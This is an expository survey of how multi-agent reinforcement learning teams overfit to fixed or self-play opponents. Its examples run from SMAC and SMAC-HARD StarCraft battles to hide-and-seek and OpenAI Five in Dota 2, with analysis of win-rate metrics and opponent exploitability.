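SMAC sets StarCraft's built-in AI to level 7, "very difficult". While building *SMAClite*, a lighter copy of the benchmark, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) noticed that the enemy units behaved very simply. They ran randomly acting agents on three maps, changing the difficulty level but keeping the random seed fixed. The enemy behaved identically every time, and the rewards agreed to at least ten decimal places. When they removed the AI player from the game, the enemy units still fought exactly the same way.

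Their explanation is that the AI player never gives the units any orders. Each map file contains a single command, which sends the enemy squad to a point near the learning team's start and has it attack whatever it meets on the way. The game engine controls the rest of the squad's behavior. They tested only three maps with random agents, but *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also reports finding this command in the map files. The original SMAC paper states that the difficulty setting "does significantly impact" how enemy units fight, but the sentence seems to be missing a "not".

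Because the enemy receives only a single command, its units get stuck if they reach their destination without noticing a target. Deng and colleagues describe teams that hide, then kill the stuck units one by one. Many trained teams win this way on a map where three stalkers and five zealots face three stalkers and six zealots.

Nobody has computed the value of a SMAC battle, but when ten marines face eleven, a competent enemy should be able to win at least half the time, since it has the extra marine and also wins if time runs out. After 2 million training steps, QMIX beat the default script 95% of the time. The script is a fixed, predictable strategy that a trained team can exploit heavily.

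### Playing back a memorised sequence

SMAC battles also start in nearly the same way each time. If a game's start and dynamics never vary, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and agents can follow it without observing the battlefield. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested how close SMAC comes to this by training versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose agents received only their own identity number and the current time step.

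On four maps, including one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side, the blind MAPPO teams did as well as teams with normal vision. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did clearly worse but still won often. There were only four maps where both blind algorithms failed. In a separate test, Ellis and colleagues used only the time step to predict the team values that QMIX had learned, and for most of a battle the error was only 5–10% of the average value.

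SMACv2 draws each squad's unit types and starting positions at random before every battle. Under these conditions, blind teams failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO with normal vision won roughly half their battles when the squads were equal in number, and very few when their 20 units faced 23. SMACv2 still uses the built-in enemy, however. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts its varied starting conditions with SMAC-HARD, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues that varies the enemy's behaviour. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents trained together can learn to ignore their observations in environments other than StarCraft too.

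### Two rules for choosing a target

SMAC-HARD lets researchers edit the enemy's script or have the enemy choose at random among several. It can also let a second learning team control the enemy squad, but the experiments described here used scripts. In one of them, on the map with ten marines against eleven, Deng and colleagues replaced the default targeting with two rules, one that has enemy marines shoot at the nearest opponent and one that has them shoot at the opponent with the least health.

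Against either rule alone, QMIX and MAPPO won all or nearly all of their battles within 2 million training steps. Deng and colleagues then trained both algorithms for the same number of steps against an enemy that picked one of the two rules at random. Over five training runs with 32 test battles each, QMIX won 59 of 160 battles (36.88%) and MAPPO won 63 (39.38%). The difference between the algorithms means little, but both did far worse than they had against a single rule.

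Replays showed why the mixture is hard. If the enemy shoots at the nearest marine, a badly wounded marine should step back, because the enemy will then target a healthier one in front. If the enemy shoots at the weakest marine, the wounded one should step forward and draw fire while its teammates shoot. The same scene can therefore require opposite moves. The marines can't see which rule the enemy is following, so they have to work it out from who gets hit. Because they all start at full health, the first moments of a battle reveal little about the rule.

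Non-stationarity cannot explain the drop, because an enemy that picks between two rules at random is still a fixed strategy. The game does not force such a low win rate either. A team trained only against the nearest-target rule would win almost every battle in which the enemy used that rule, which is about half of them. Both algorithms were below that after 2 million steps. A team that could tell the rules apart early in the battle should do even better than the team trained against one rule.

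The most likely explanation is that the mixture makes learning harder. The same retreat works in one battle and fails in the next, so the returns are noisier and the team learns less from each result. The learned values support this explanation. At 2 million steps, the average value was 1.03 against the nearest-target rule and 0.76 against the weakest-target rule, but 0.58 against the mixture. A perfect reply to the mixture could not have a value above about 0.9, the average of the first two figures, but 0.58 is below both of them.

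### Scripts the team has never met

In the next experiment, Deng and colleagues trained four algorithms for 10 million steps against the default script, froze the policies and tested them against SMAC-HARD's mixed scripts. Large language models had written those scripts and revised them after simulated battles until the win rates settled. Across 23 maps, 60 of the 92 win rates were zero, and all four algorithms scored zero on 12 of the maps.

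A win rate of zero could mean that the team had overfitted to the default script, or only that the new scripts were stronger. SMAC-HARD also reports results for teams trained directly against the new scripts, which helps to separate these explanations. The table gives QMIX's win rates in per cent.

| Battle | Default script, 2M steps | Trained on default (10M steps), tested on new scripts | Trained on new scripts, 2M steps | Trained on new scripts, 10M steps |
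|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 marines v 11 | 95 | 0 | 36 | 68 |
| 25 marines v 25 | 98 | 0 | 53 | 78 |
| 2 stalkers v 1 spine crawler | 99 | 0 | 2 | 76 |
| Mixed squad of 10 v 12 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 stalkers v 5 zealots | 78 | 53 | 21 | 34 |
| 2 marines v 1 zealot | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 23 maps | 78 | 12 | 38 | 58 |

With 25 marines on each side, QMIX could learn to beat the new scripts 78% of the time, but the team trained on the default script never beat them, which shows that it had overfit to a single opponent. In the battle between two marines and one zealot, none of the five algorithms trained on the new scripts won any battles after 10 million steps. Under the default script, the zealot turns towards whichever marine is attacking, so the marines can take turns attacking and keep it walking back and forth. Under the new script, it chases one marine throughout, and that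 marine has to run very precisely while the other shoots. A zero win rate on this map therefore shows that the task became much harder, but it is little evidence of overfitting.

Memorised action sequences explain only part of the failure. On the four maps where blind teams could not learn, the agents must have used what they saw, but 15 of their 16 scores against the new scripts were zero. A team may use its observations and still have learned to respond to only one opponent.

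Stalkers were the main exception. When three stalkers faced five zealots, teams trained on the default script beat the new scripts 53% of the time with QMIX, 54% with MAPPO and 86% with QPLEX, another value-factorisation method. Deng and colleagues point out that these scores tend to rise with the number of zealots, contrary to what one would expect. Their explanation is that three stalkers can beat three zealots by just attacking, but against five they have to learn kiting, which also works against the new scripts. QPLEX's win rate rose steadily from 36% against three zealots to 51% against four and 86% against five, but QMIX did best against four. HAPPO, a variant of MAPPO, won 37% of its games against three zealots and none against four or five.

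Kiting probably carries over to the new scripts because it depends so little on which stalker the zealots chase. That stalker should back away while the others shoot. Such a tactic can win even when it is predictable, unlike any move in rock-paper-scissors. However, the new scripts were not trained to beat these stalkers, so the test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the stalkers are.

In the stalker row of the table, QMIX teams trained on the default script surprisingly won 53% of games against the new scripts, while QMIX teams trained on the new scripts won only 34%. Training against the simpler enemy apparently worked better, at least for this algorithm. MAPPO reached 94% on the same map when it trained on the new scripts.

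### How much is slow learning?

The table's last two columns show that training time accounts for part of the difficulty. On the ten-against-eleven map, QMIX rose from 36% after 2 million steps to 68% after 10 million, and MAPPO from 38% to 57%. Both ended above the roughly 50% expected of a specialist in one rule in the two-rule experiment. Averaged over all 23 maps, QMIX rose from 38% to 58%, so its results at 2 million steps understate what it can learn.

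Longer training did not always help. QPLEX won 53% of games on the ten-against-eleven map after 2 million steps and none after 10 million. No algorithm won more than 13% when 27 marines faced 30, or more than 7% when six hydralisks, another ranged unit, faced eight zealots. It is unclear whether even longer training would help on these maps. In a different team-combat game, *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) found that all six baseline algorithms still lost to the scripted opponents after 40 million steps and first won half their games after 51 to 166 million. The strongest baseline eventually won 579 of 600 games against the same scripts.

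### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work reproduces the main pattern. In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained seven algorithms for 10 million steps on six SMAC-HARD maps. With ten marines against eleven, QMIX won 65.2% and MAPPO 53.0%, close to the earlier figures. With three stalkers and five zealots on each side, QMIX won 34.9% and MAPPO 71.0%. On the ordinary SMAC version of that map, *MAGIC* (2026) reports 92.4% for QMIX and 94.1% for MAPPO. The gap between the two algorithms on this map is therefore 36 points when the scripts vary and less than two when they don't, though the training set-ups may differ.

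MAPPO was clearly ahead of QMIX on four of the six maps and clearly behind on one, so neither was best on every map. The new algorithm, MARPO, came first on five maps and was less than a point behind MAPPO on the sixth. It extends MAPPO by letting the next action influence each update and by adjusting the limits on update size during training. MARPO's designers chose the maps and left out the hardest ones, yet MARPO won only 74.3% of games with ten marines against eleven.

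Jo and colleagues' method, S2Q, keeps separate estimates for the second- and third-best joint actions, so the team can switch quickly if one of them turns out to be better. On a SMAC-HARD map with five marines against six, the agents began by attacking greedily and later found that moving into formation first worked better. S2Q beat every baseline on the three SMAC-HARD maps they tried. However, most of their StarCraft results come from SMAC-Hard+, which despite its name consists of difficult ordinary SMAC maps with the default script.

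Other researchers have widened the range of opponents. *AVA* (2025), which tests a vision-language model as a StarCraft commander, uses three scripted enemy styles per scenario and picks among them at random during evaluation. *SLICR* (2026) adds frozen trained teams to the scripted opponents in SMAC-HARD. Some recent methods have the team infer which script it faces. But neither scripts nor frozen teams adapt to what the learning team has become good at.

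## StarCraft squads trained against each other

Only one squad learned in the SMAC battles. Li and colleagues based their conclusion about fixed strategies on the StarCraft II Battle Arena, where learning algorithms can control both squads. The arena also has a mode in which one squad learns against frozen opponents, and those battles are better evidence about fixed strategies.

### Mirrored battles and two modes

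The arena keeps most of SMAC's rules. In seven of its ten scenarios the squads are identical, from three marines on each side up to 25. In the other three, one squad has fewer units: five marines against six, ten against eleven, or a mixed squad of ten against one of twelve.

A battle between identical squads can still be unfair because starting positions matter. From recordings of many battles, Li and colleagues found that three soldiers standing side by side, all facing the enemy, win more often than three standing one behind another. They therefore mirror the starting positions and show each squad the map as if it had started from the same side. A squad gains reward for damaging and killing enemy units and loses reward when its own units are damaged or killed. If time runs out with units alive on both sides, both squads receive a penalty, which discourages hiding. Because of this penalty,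 the training rewards do not quite sum to zero, although one squad's win is still the other's loss.

The experiments compare eight algorithms. Five are value-based (QMIX, VDN, QPLEX, QTRAN and IQL). VDN adds up the agents' separate values, QPLEX and QTRAN combine those values in more flexible ways, and in IQL each agent learns alone. The other three, COMA, FOP and DOP, adjust the agents' policies directly. DOP uses a critic that splits the team's value into one contribution per agent.

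In the paired mode, each algorithm plays against all eight, including a copy of itself, and both squads learn for 10 million steps. In the mixed mode, one squad learns for 2 million steps against nine frozen opponents. These are a trained squad from each of the eight algorithms and the built-in script, and the arena picks one at random for each battle. Li and colleagues ran every case five times, tested the squads at regular intervals in 32 battles, and reported the median win rate.

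### Why the win rates cannot all rise

When both squads learned, the win rates fluctuated throughout. DOP took an early lead. QMIX, VDN and QPLEX improved steadily and nearly caught up by the end, while the policy-based algorithms tended to decline. In ordinary SMAC, many algorithms reach win rates near 100%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to each side adjusting to the other.

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate of algorithm $i$ against algorithm $j$. Only one squad can win a battle, and some battles are draws, so

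$$W_{ij} + W_{ji} \le 1 .$$

Each battle has at most one winner, so the mean win rate across all 64 pairings cannot exceed 50%, however well the squads play. An algorithm playing its own copy wins at most half the battles on average, so even one that won every battle against its seven rivals would average at most about 94%. When the win rates of QMIX, VDN and QPLEX rise, either the other algorithms are losing more often or fewer battles are ending in draws. The curves show that these three improved relative to the others, but not whether they got better at StarCraft.

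Self-play win rates are also a poor measure of progress in other games. In *PyTAG* (2024), which trains agents on tabletop games, the win rate stayed near 50% for most games. In tic-tac-toe it fell almost to zero as the agents improved, because two good players always draw.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes a more informative test, in which copies of the policy saved at regular intervals all play one another. The win rates go in a table, with the oldest copy first. If training steadily improves the policy, each copy beats all the earlier ones. If training cycles through strategies, the newest copy may beat its predecessor and still lose to a much older one.

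*ShuttleArena* (2026) applies this kind of test to simulated badminton. Partway through training, the researchers switched the player from recent opponents only to a more varied set. Copies saved after the switch had high win rates against many of those saved before it. The StarCraft arena's published curves only compare squads at the same stage of training, so they don't show whether the squads steadily improved or cycled through strategies.

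### Rankings that change with the scenario

Li and colleagues count an algorithm as leading in a scenario if its median win rate exceeds every other algorithm's by at least 1/32, or one test battle. By this measure, DOP led in four of the seven symmetric scenarios and QMIX in two for most of training. The others led only occasionally and in only one scenario, and no algorithm led in all seven.

Near a 50% win rate, a test of 32 battles has a 95% uncertainty of about 17 percentage points either way. With the 200 rallies per pairing in *ShuttleArena*, the uncertainty is still about seven points. Averaging over eight opponents and five runs reduces this noise, but a lead of three points, or one battle in 32, could still be chance. The larger gaps are more convincing. With eight marines a side, DOP and QMIX finished almost level, but DOP was far ahead with 25 marines and with a mixed squad of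 marines, marauders and a healer. FOP did well in two scenarios with stalkers and zealots and poorly with 25 marines.

*TABX* (2026), which introduces a second squad-battle simulator, helps explain why rankings change. It compares MAPPO with IPPO, a version without the centralised critic, in which each agent judges its policy from its own view. Over five training runs against scripted enemies, IPPO did better in three scenarios where a unit could see most of what mattered to it. In scenarios where the units start out facing different ways and enemies approach from outside their view, the centralised critic estimated future rewards much more accurately. Extra information during training helps when the agents' own views leave out something important, but otherwise it can mislead the critic. When separately trained squads played one another, MAPPO had the best average, although IPPO is the better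 choice in some scenarios.

Another weakness of averaging over opponents, which *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out, is that adding a copy of an opponent changes the average. Suppose an algorithm wins 70% of its battles against X and 40% against Y, an average of 55%. If two near-copies of X join the test, the average rises to 62.5%, although the algorithm plays the same way. In the arena, five of the eight algorithms are value-based, and four of those perform at about the same level. An algorithm that happens to do well against those four gets credit for it several times. Nash averaging avoids the problem by weighting each opponent according to its share in an equilibrium of the win-rate table, so copies split one weight between them.

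### Five marines against six

In one unequal battle, Li and colleagues gave six marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm in the symmetric scenarios, and had every algorithm play against it with five marines. Nearly all of them, including DOP, lost almost every time. Only QMIX made occasional slight progress late in training.

Frederick Lanchester's square law, a simple model of shooting battles, shows why one extra marine matters so much. If each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies still firing, the difference between the squares of the two squad sizes stays constant. Six against five gives $36 - 25 = 11$, so when the last of the five dies, the larger squad still has the strength of $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ marines. StarCraft marines can focus their fire or step back when wounded, but these tactics may not make up for being one marine short against an opponent that learns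 them too.

COMA always had six marines against five, so its success mainly suggests that the smaller squad has very little chance of winning this battle, whichever algorithm trains it. To test whether the scenario changes which algorithm is best, Li and colleagues would have needed battles in which another algorithm had six marines and COMA had five.

### Does the conclusion about fixed strategies follow?

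The fluctuations in the paired mode do not show whether a fixed strategy could win consistently, because both strategies kept changing. In the seven symmetric scenarios no fixed strategy can, since any strategy can face a copy of itself. With five marines against six, however, a fixed strategy may well win consistently for the larger squad, which won almost every battle even while it was still learning.

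The mixed mode comes closer to a test because its nine frozen opponents together form one fixed mixture. The win rates of all eight algorithms rose steadily against this mixture and fluctuated much less than in the paired mode. DOP reached about 80%, averaged over all ten scenarios. No algorithm won more than half its battles with five marines against six, so DOP must have averaged at least nearly 79% in the seven symmetric scenarios, even if it won every battle in the other two unequal ones.

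In a symmetric battle, an equilibrium mixture would have held DOP to a 50% win rate. The nine frozen opponents fell about 28 percentage points short of that, which is only a lower bound on their exploitability. The choice of learner matters, since COMA and IQL did not reach 40% against the same opponents with 25 marines a side or with the mixed squads of ten.

It is unclear from the 80% how much of the problem was predictability, because the nine opponents included the built-in script and squads from weak algorithms, which a competent squad might beat without learning their habits. The direct test would be to train new squads for a long time against one strong frozen squad, such as DOP's after 10 million steps, but Li and colleagues did not run it.

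*A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares frozen and adapting opponents in Kuhn poker, a much smaller game than StarCraft, with two players, three cards and a single bet. The experiment forced one player to always check, then fold if the opponent bet. This player lost 0.228 per hand against a frozen opponent that had learned equilibrium play before the restriction. Against an opponent that kept learning, it lost 0.926, close to the maximum of 1, because the opponent learned to bet every time. A squad's record against frozen opponents can therefore greatly understate how badly it would do against one that trains to beat it.

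### Better sparring partners

Li and colleagues also tested whether squads learn more from other learners than from the script. For each scenario they trained 24 squads, using each algorithm three times: against a learning opponent, against the nine frozen opponents, and against the script alone. Every squad from the first two groups then fought every script-trained squad. On average, squads trained against learning or frozen opponents won more often than the script-trained squads, and those trained against learning opponents did slightly better than those trained against frozen ones.

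Beating script-trained squads is a modest achievement, because the SMAC-HARD results showed that such squads often win no games when the script changes. The small advantage of training against learning opponents rather than frozen ones is also hard to interpret, because training lasts 10 million steps in the paired mode and 2 million in the mixed mode. Li and colleagues credit the evolving opponents, but five times as much training could produce the same gap.

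In three of the four scenarios tested, DOP and QMIX squads that trained against the nine frozen opponents also learned to beat the built-in script sooner than squads that trained only against the script. With eight marines a side, however, the script-trained squads reached a 100% win rate against it and the others ended slightly lower.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) gives one reason to expect that a team learns more from opponents that are also learning. In it, an attacker designs units to get past a team of defenders. The defenders' survival time rose and fell as each side adapted to the other. When the attacker flanked, the defenders learned to spread out. The attacker then switched to attacking in tandem, and the defenders learned to focus their fire. When the researchers stopped one side from adapting, the other side's development soon stalled.

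### Territory Paint Wars: an even match between two players getting worse

Agents that train together can also push each other toward bad strategies. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent paints each tile it stands on and can lock a tile so that the opponent cannot repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. Each side has only one agent, so the game doesn't involve teamwork.

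The first version of the program had five implementation errors, such as a bonus for locked tiles that outweighed every other reward, and its agent won only 26.8% of games against a player that moves at random. Once Singh fixed the errors, the agent won 73.5% of these games after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Fewer than 2% of games end in ties, so the random player was then beating the trained agent in nearly four games out of five.

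The agents' win rate against each other stayed near 50% throughout, so it did not reveal their weakness against other opponents. Singh's explanation is that each agent specialised in countering the other's habits at the same pace, so neither pulled ahead. Against other opponents, these specialised skills were useless or harmful.

The end state that Singh describes as a Nash equilibrium between two specialists cannot be an equilibrium of the win-loss game. That game is fair and zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy would win at least half its matches against anyone, including a random player. Either the two agents had not reached an equilibrium, or they had reached one in the game defined by their training rewards. Both agents earn reward for every tile they lock, so the training game is not zero-sum, and an equilibrium in it does not guarantee any particular win rate.

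To remedy this, Singh replaced one learner with the random player in 20% of training games. After 12,000 games, the other learner won an average of 77.1% of its matches against a random player across ten runs trained from scratch, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. Because the random player was both a training opponent and the test opponent, the experiment shows that regular practice against an opponent keeps an agent able to beat it, but not how the agent would do against a new one. The collapse to 21.6% also comes from a single run, while the recovery comes from ten.

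An agent can also win almost every game against its learning partner and still do poorly against another opponent. In one variant, Singh left the agent's inputs unscaled, so positions ranged from 0 to 9 while step counts went up to 250. By the 8,400th game, this agent was winning 97% to 100% of its recent games against its learning partner, but it ended up winning only 12.6% of its games against the random player.

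Playing only against the current opponent does not always lead to collapse. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports top-level play in an online strategy game from training against the latest policy alone, with a reward only at the end of each game. Singh's result therefore shows that an even record can hide a decline, but not that a decline is inevitable.

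### Alpha-Kitten: strong against outsiders, weak among peers

Adding outside opponents to training has a drawback, which *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) measured in the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the exploding kitten without holding a defuse card loses. Ananda Kumar trained agents in five ways and evaluated them over 1.33 million games.

In the baseline recipe, a network first copies six teachers: a rule-based bot and five agents trained with different algorithms. It then plays 1.25 million games against a growing population. Part of the population is fixed, including the teachers and a random player, and the rest is earlier versions of the agent, saved every 10,000 games. A second recipe differs only in drawing at least 40% of opponents from the fixed group. By the end of training, this agent was still playing nearly 60% of its games against fixed opponents.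 In a third recipe, all six teachers are saved versions of one agent trained with a single algorithm, and the fixed opponents come from that algorithm too.

Ananda Kumar then had the 20 strongest agents play one another, with 2,000 games per pair, and tested them against four outside opponents. The table shows the average results for three of the recipes.

| Recipe | Two language models' win rate against it | Its win rate against a random player | Its win rate against a rule-based bot | Average rank among the 20 agents |
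|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| More games against fixed opponents | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| Teachers from one algorithm | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The recipe with more fixed opponents was best against all four outsiders, but its agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th among their peers. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly meets its own earlier versions learns to beat strong players that resemble it, the kind it faces in the final tournament, while an agent that keeps meeting fixed opponents learns to handle unfamiliar styles.

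The comparison with the baseline is clean because only one setting differs. But only the two language models were new opponents, since the random player and the rule-based bot were also in the training population. Neither language model was strong, and one won half its games against the random player. The three agents from the recipe that did best against outsiders are all saved versions from a single training run, so a second run might produce a different ranking.

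The ranking also depends on whether agents are ranked by games won or by opponents beaten. In a larger round robin of 50 agents, one agent from the baseline recipe won 58.5% of its games, more than any other, but it beat only 38 of its 49 opponents, which placed it eighth by that measure. It won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The eventual champion, which came from the recipe with a single teaching algorithm, won 57.0% of its games, beat 47 opponents and won at least 49% of its games against every opponent.

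The number of games an agent wins measures how well it exploits the field. Its lowest win rate against any opponent is closer to a guarantee. The champion's lowest win rate against these 49 opponents was 49%, just short of the 50% ceiling. An agent trained specifically to beat the champion might have lowered that figure, but nobody trained one.

No single ranking could match all the results. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of all possible trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The figure would be 25% if every pairing were a coin flip, so close contests account for some of these cycles. But they do not explain all the disagreement with the ratings, because the lower-rated agent won by a statistically significant margin in 26 of the 190 pairings, and chance alone would produce about five such results.

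### A ladder winner against a human

A tournament between teams can also leave a weakness undiscovered. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, a game between teams of five different characters, six algorithms trained on the same mix of opponents. Each learner played 60% of its games against its current self, 20% against its saved copies, and the rest against fixed models and scripts. One frozen team per algorithm then entered a tournament with three scripts, where each pair played 200 games on unseen maps, swapping ends. A version of IPPO with memory came first. Because each algorithm contributed a single trained team, the tournament ranks nine particular strategies and is weaker evidence about which algorithm is best.

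One of the game's designers, an expert player, then played the winning team, controlling all five opposing characters, and won 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. In 960 games on the same maps, no other entrant had beaten that team by more than 14 points. The designer used 89% of the characters' special abilities within four moves of a teammate's, so that their effects combined. The trained team did this with 57%, about what random timing would produce, because each of its agents decides separately when to act. The margin was probably this large partly because the human had designed the game and had unlimited time for each move.

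## Hide-and-seek and Dota 2: teams trained by playing themselves

In 2019 OpenAI published two experiments in which teams learned by self-play on a far larger scale than the StarCraft squads. In simulated hide-and-seek, both teams kept learning through hundreds of millions of games, so the researchers could watch strategies and counter-strategies appear. In the commercial video game Dota 2, OpenAI trained one team for ten months and then let the public play against it for four days. The team won 99.4% of those games, which looks like strong evidence that a fixed strategy can win consistently.

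### Boxes, ramps and locks

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. An agent can move, drag an object, or lock it in place so that the other team cannot move it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns any reward. After that, the hiders earn 1 at each step when all of them are out of sight and lose 1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents also lose reward for going too far outside the play area, but they earn no reward for touching a box.

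Each agent acts on its own view and memory. Hiders and seekers all use copies of the current version of one policy network. When the researchers gave every agent a separate network, the same strategies appeared, but only after more games. The table shows the order in which the strategies emerged.

| Who changed | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
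| Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them before building | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a loose box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building | Later in the same training |

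Riding a box works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. The researchers had not planned for this. They had expected locking the ramps to be the last new strategy, and for about 270 million games that seemed right. A strategy can therefore hold up against a learning opponent for a very long time and still be beatable.

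Baker and colleagues report no return to earlier strategies, even though the teams trained against only their current opponents. One likely reason is that the hiders' later tricks add to the earlier ones. Hiders who lock the ramps still build shelters, and hiders who lock the spare boxes can still lock the ramps. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper gains an answer to rock but loses the answer to scissors. The hiders could keep all their answers, though this took some preparation time.

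The sequence of strategies also depended on the variety of the games and the size of the training run. When the researchers varied the rooms, team sizes and starting positions less, fewer of the strategies appeared. In at least one case the hiders learned to run around with a box as a moving shield and never built shelters. With the default settings, reaching the ramp defence took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion frames, in about 34 hours. OpenAI reports that runs using much less data for each update never reached it in the number of games allowed. So when two learning teams stop inventing new strategies, the cause may be a limited environment or a small training run, and the last strategy may still be easy to beat.

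### Testing skill outside the game

As in the StarCraft battles, results between two learners are a poor measure of progress. Ratings based on wins against earlier versions are more reliable, but they cannot show whether a team has learned something new or only improved an old skill. Baker and colleagues therefore tested the agents on five tasks outside the game.

Two of the tasks test memory. In one, an agent watches objects move out of sight to the left or right and then has to say how many went each way. In the other, it has to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. The remaining three involve handling objects: locking several boxes in an order the agent must discover, moving boxes onto marked spots, and building a shelter around a cylinder. The researchers compared agents from hide-and-seek with agents that had no earlier training and with agents that had practised exploring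 by earning reward for reaching rarely visited situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the untrained agents and the explorers at locking a box and returning, locking boxes in order, and moving boxes onto marked spots. They did slightly worse than the explorers at counting. On the shelter task they matched the untrained agents in the end but learned a little more slowly, which is surprising given how many shelters they had built. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' skills were entangled with the game where they learned them. A sequence of increasingly clever strategies is therefore weak evidence of general ability, and a team that counters one kind of opponent well may have few skills that still work when the situation changes.

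### How five copies of one network play Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and collects gold to buy equipment. Streams of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march from each base towards the other. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. It wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the ancient. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the AI system OpenAI Five makes around 20,000 decisions for each hero.

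OpenAI Five consists of five copies of one network with about 159 million parameters. Each copy controls one hero and has its own memory. Teammates in Dota share their vision, so the copies receive nearly identical inputs, one of which identifies the hero that the copy controls. The network also pools part of the five copies' internal summaries, so each copy can respond to small differences in what its teammates see. This comes close to the single coordinator that game theorists use to model a team, although each copy draws its own actions at random, without a shared random signal. However, each copy makes 7.5 decisions per second, so it can respond to its teammates' moves almost at once.

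Winning is a rare signal in such a long game, so the agents also earned reward for things like collecting resources, and lost some when their heroes died. OpenAI subtracted each team's reward from the other's, which kept the training game zero-sum. A setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, determined how much the heroes shared. If $\rho_i$ is hero $i$'s own reward and $\bar\rho$ is the team average, the hero trained on

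$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho .$$

OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. In short experiments, the most selfish setting worked best at the start, probably because a hero can more easily tell which of its actions earned the reward, but $\tau = 0.5$ then overtook it. At $\tau = 1$ all five heroes have the same payoff, as in an adversarial team game.

### One game in five against an older version

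In 80% of training games the latest version of OpenAI Five played itself, and in the other 20% it played an older version. This was meant to avoid what the researchers call strategy collapse, in which a policy that only needs to beat the version just before it loses the ability to play well against other opponents.

The older opponents were not all equally likely to appear. Each stored version $i$ had a quality score $q_i$, and the training system picked it with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. Every ten rounds of training, the current version joined the store with a score equal to the highest one there. Whenever the current team beat version $i$, the system lowered that version's score:

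$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}, \qquad \eta = 0.01,$$

where $N$ is the number of stored versions. If the older version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how often a version gets picked. If the current team beats version $i$ with probability $w_i$, the score therefore falls by $\eta w_i / N$ on average for each game played against the store.

Suppose the store holds 100 versions, and the current team beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. After 50,000 games against the store, the two versions' scores differ by 2, so the harder one appears about seven times as often as the easier one. OpenAI Five played mostly recent versions when it was improving quickly and a much wider range when progress slowed.

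Berner and colleagues compare this scheme to fictitious play, but OpenAI Five always played its latest policy, not an average of its policies, so the guarantees for average policies in two-player games don't carry over. Their published experiments vary the team spirit, the number of heroes and several other settings, but not the 20% share of older opponents, so they don't show how much those opponents helped.

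### A smaller game than the one people play

OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without items or bonuses that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, rather than the network, chose the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. These rules also controlled the courier, a unit that delivers purchases.

OpenAI (2019) had tried to add more heroes, training with up to 25. After several weeks, play with the new heroes had reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for professional opponents. The results below are therefore weak evidence about the full game.

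Within these limits, OpenAI varied the training games widely to prepare the team for human strategies. It chose heroes at random, changed their starting strength and gold, and swapped some of their items. In real matches the two teams take turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI used a separate program for this. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, few enough for OpenAI Five to estimate its chance of winning in each matchup. The program then picked the hero that left the highest estimated chance of winning against the opponent's best replies, the same calculation as in the minimax theorem. However, the estimates came from games in which OpenAI Five controlled both sides, and humans play some heroes very differently.

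### Losing to professionals, then beating them

In its first matches against professionals, in August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret and then both of its games at The International, the annual world championship. Early versions preferred large group fights. They could win in under 20 minutes if the fights went well but had no way to recover if opponents avoided those fights. All five defeats that Berner and colleagues list lasted more than 35 minutes.

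OpenAI then kept training the same team, with about eight times as much computation in total. By April 2019 it had experienced roughly 45,000 years of play, and it beat the version from the world championship in 99.9% of games. That win rate slightly overstates the improvement, because the older version had trained on an earlier release of Dota 2.

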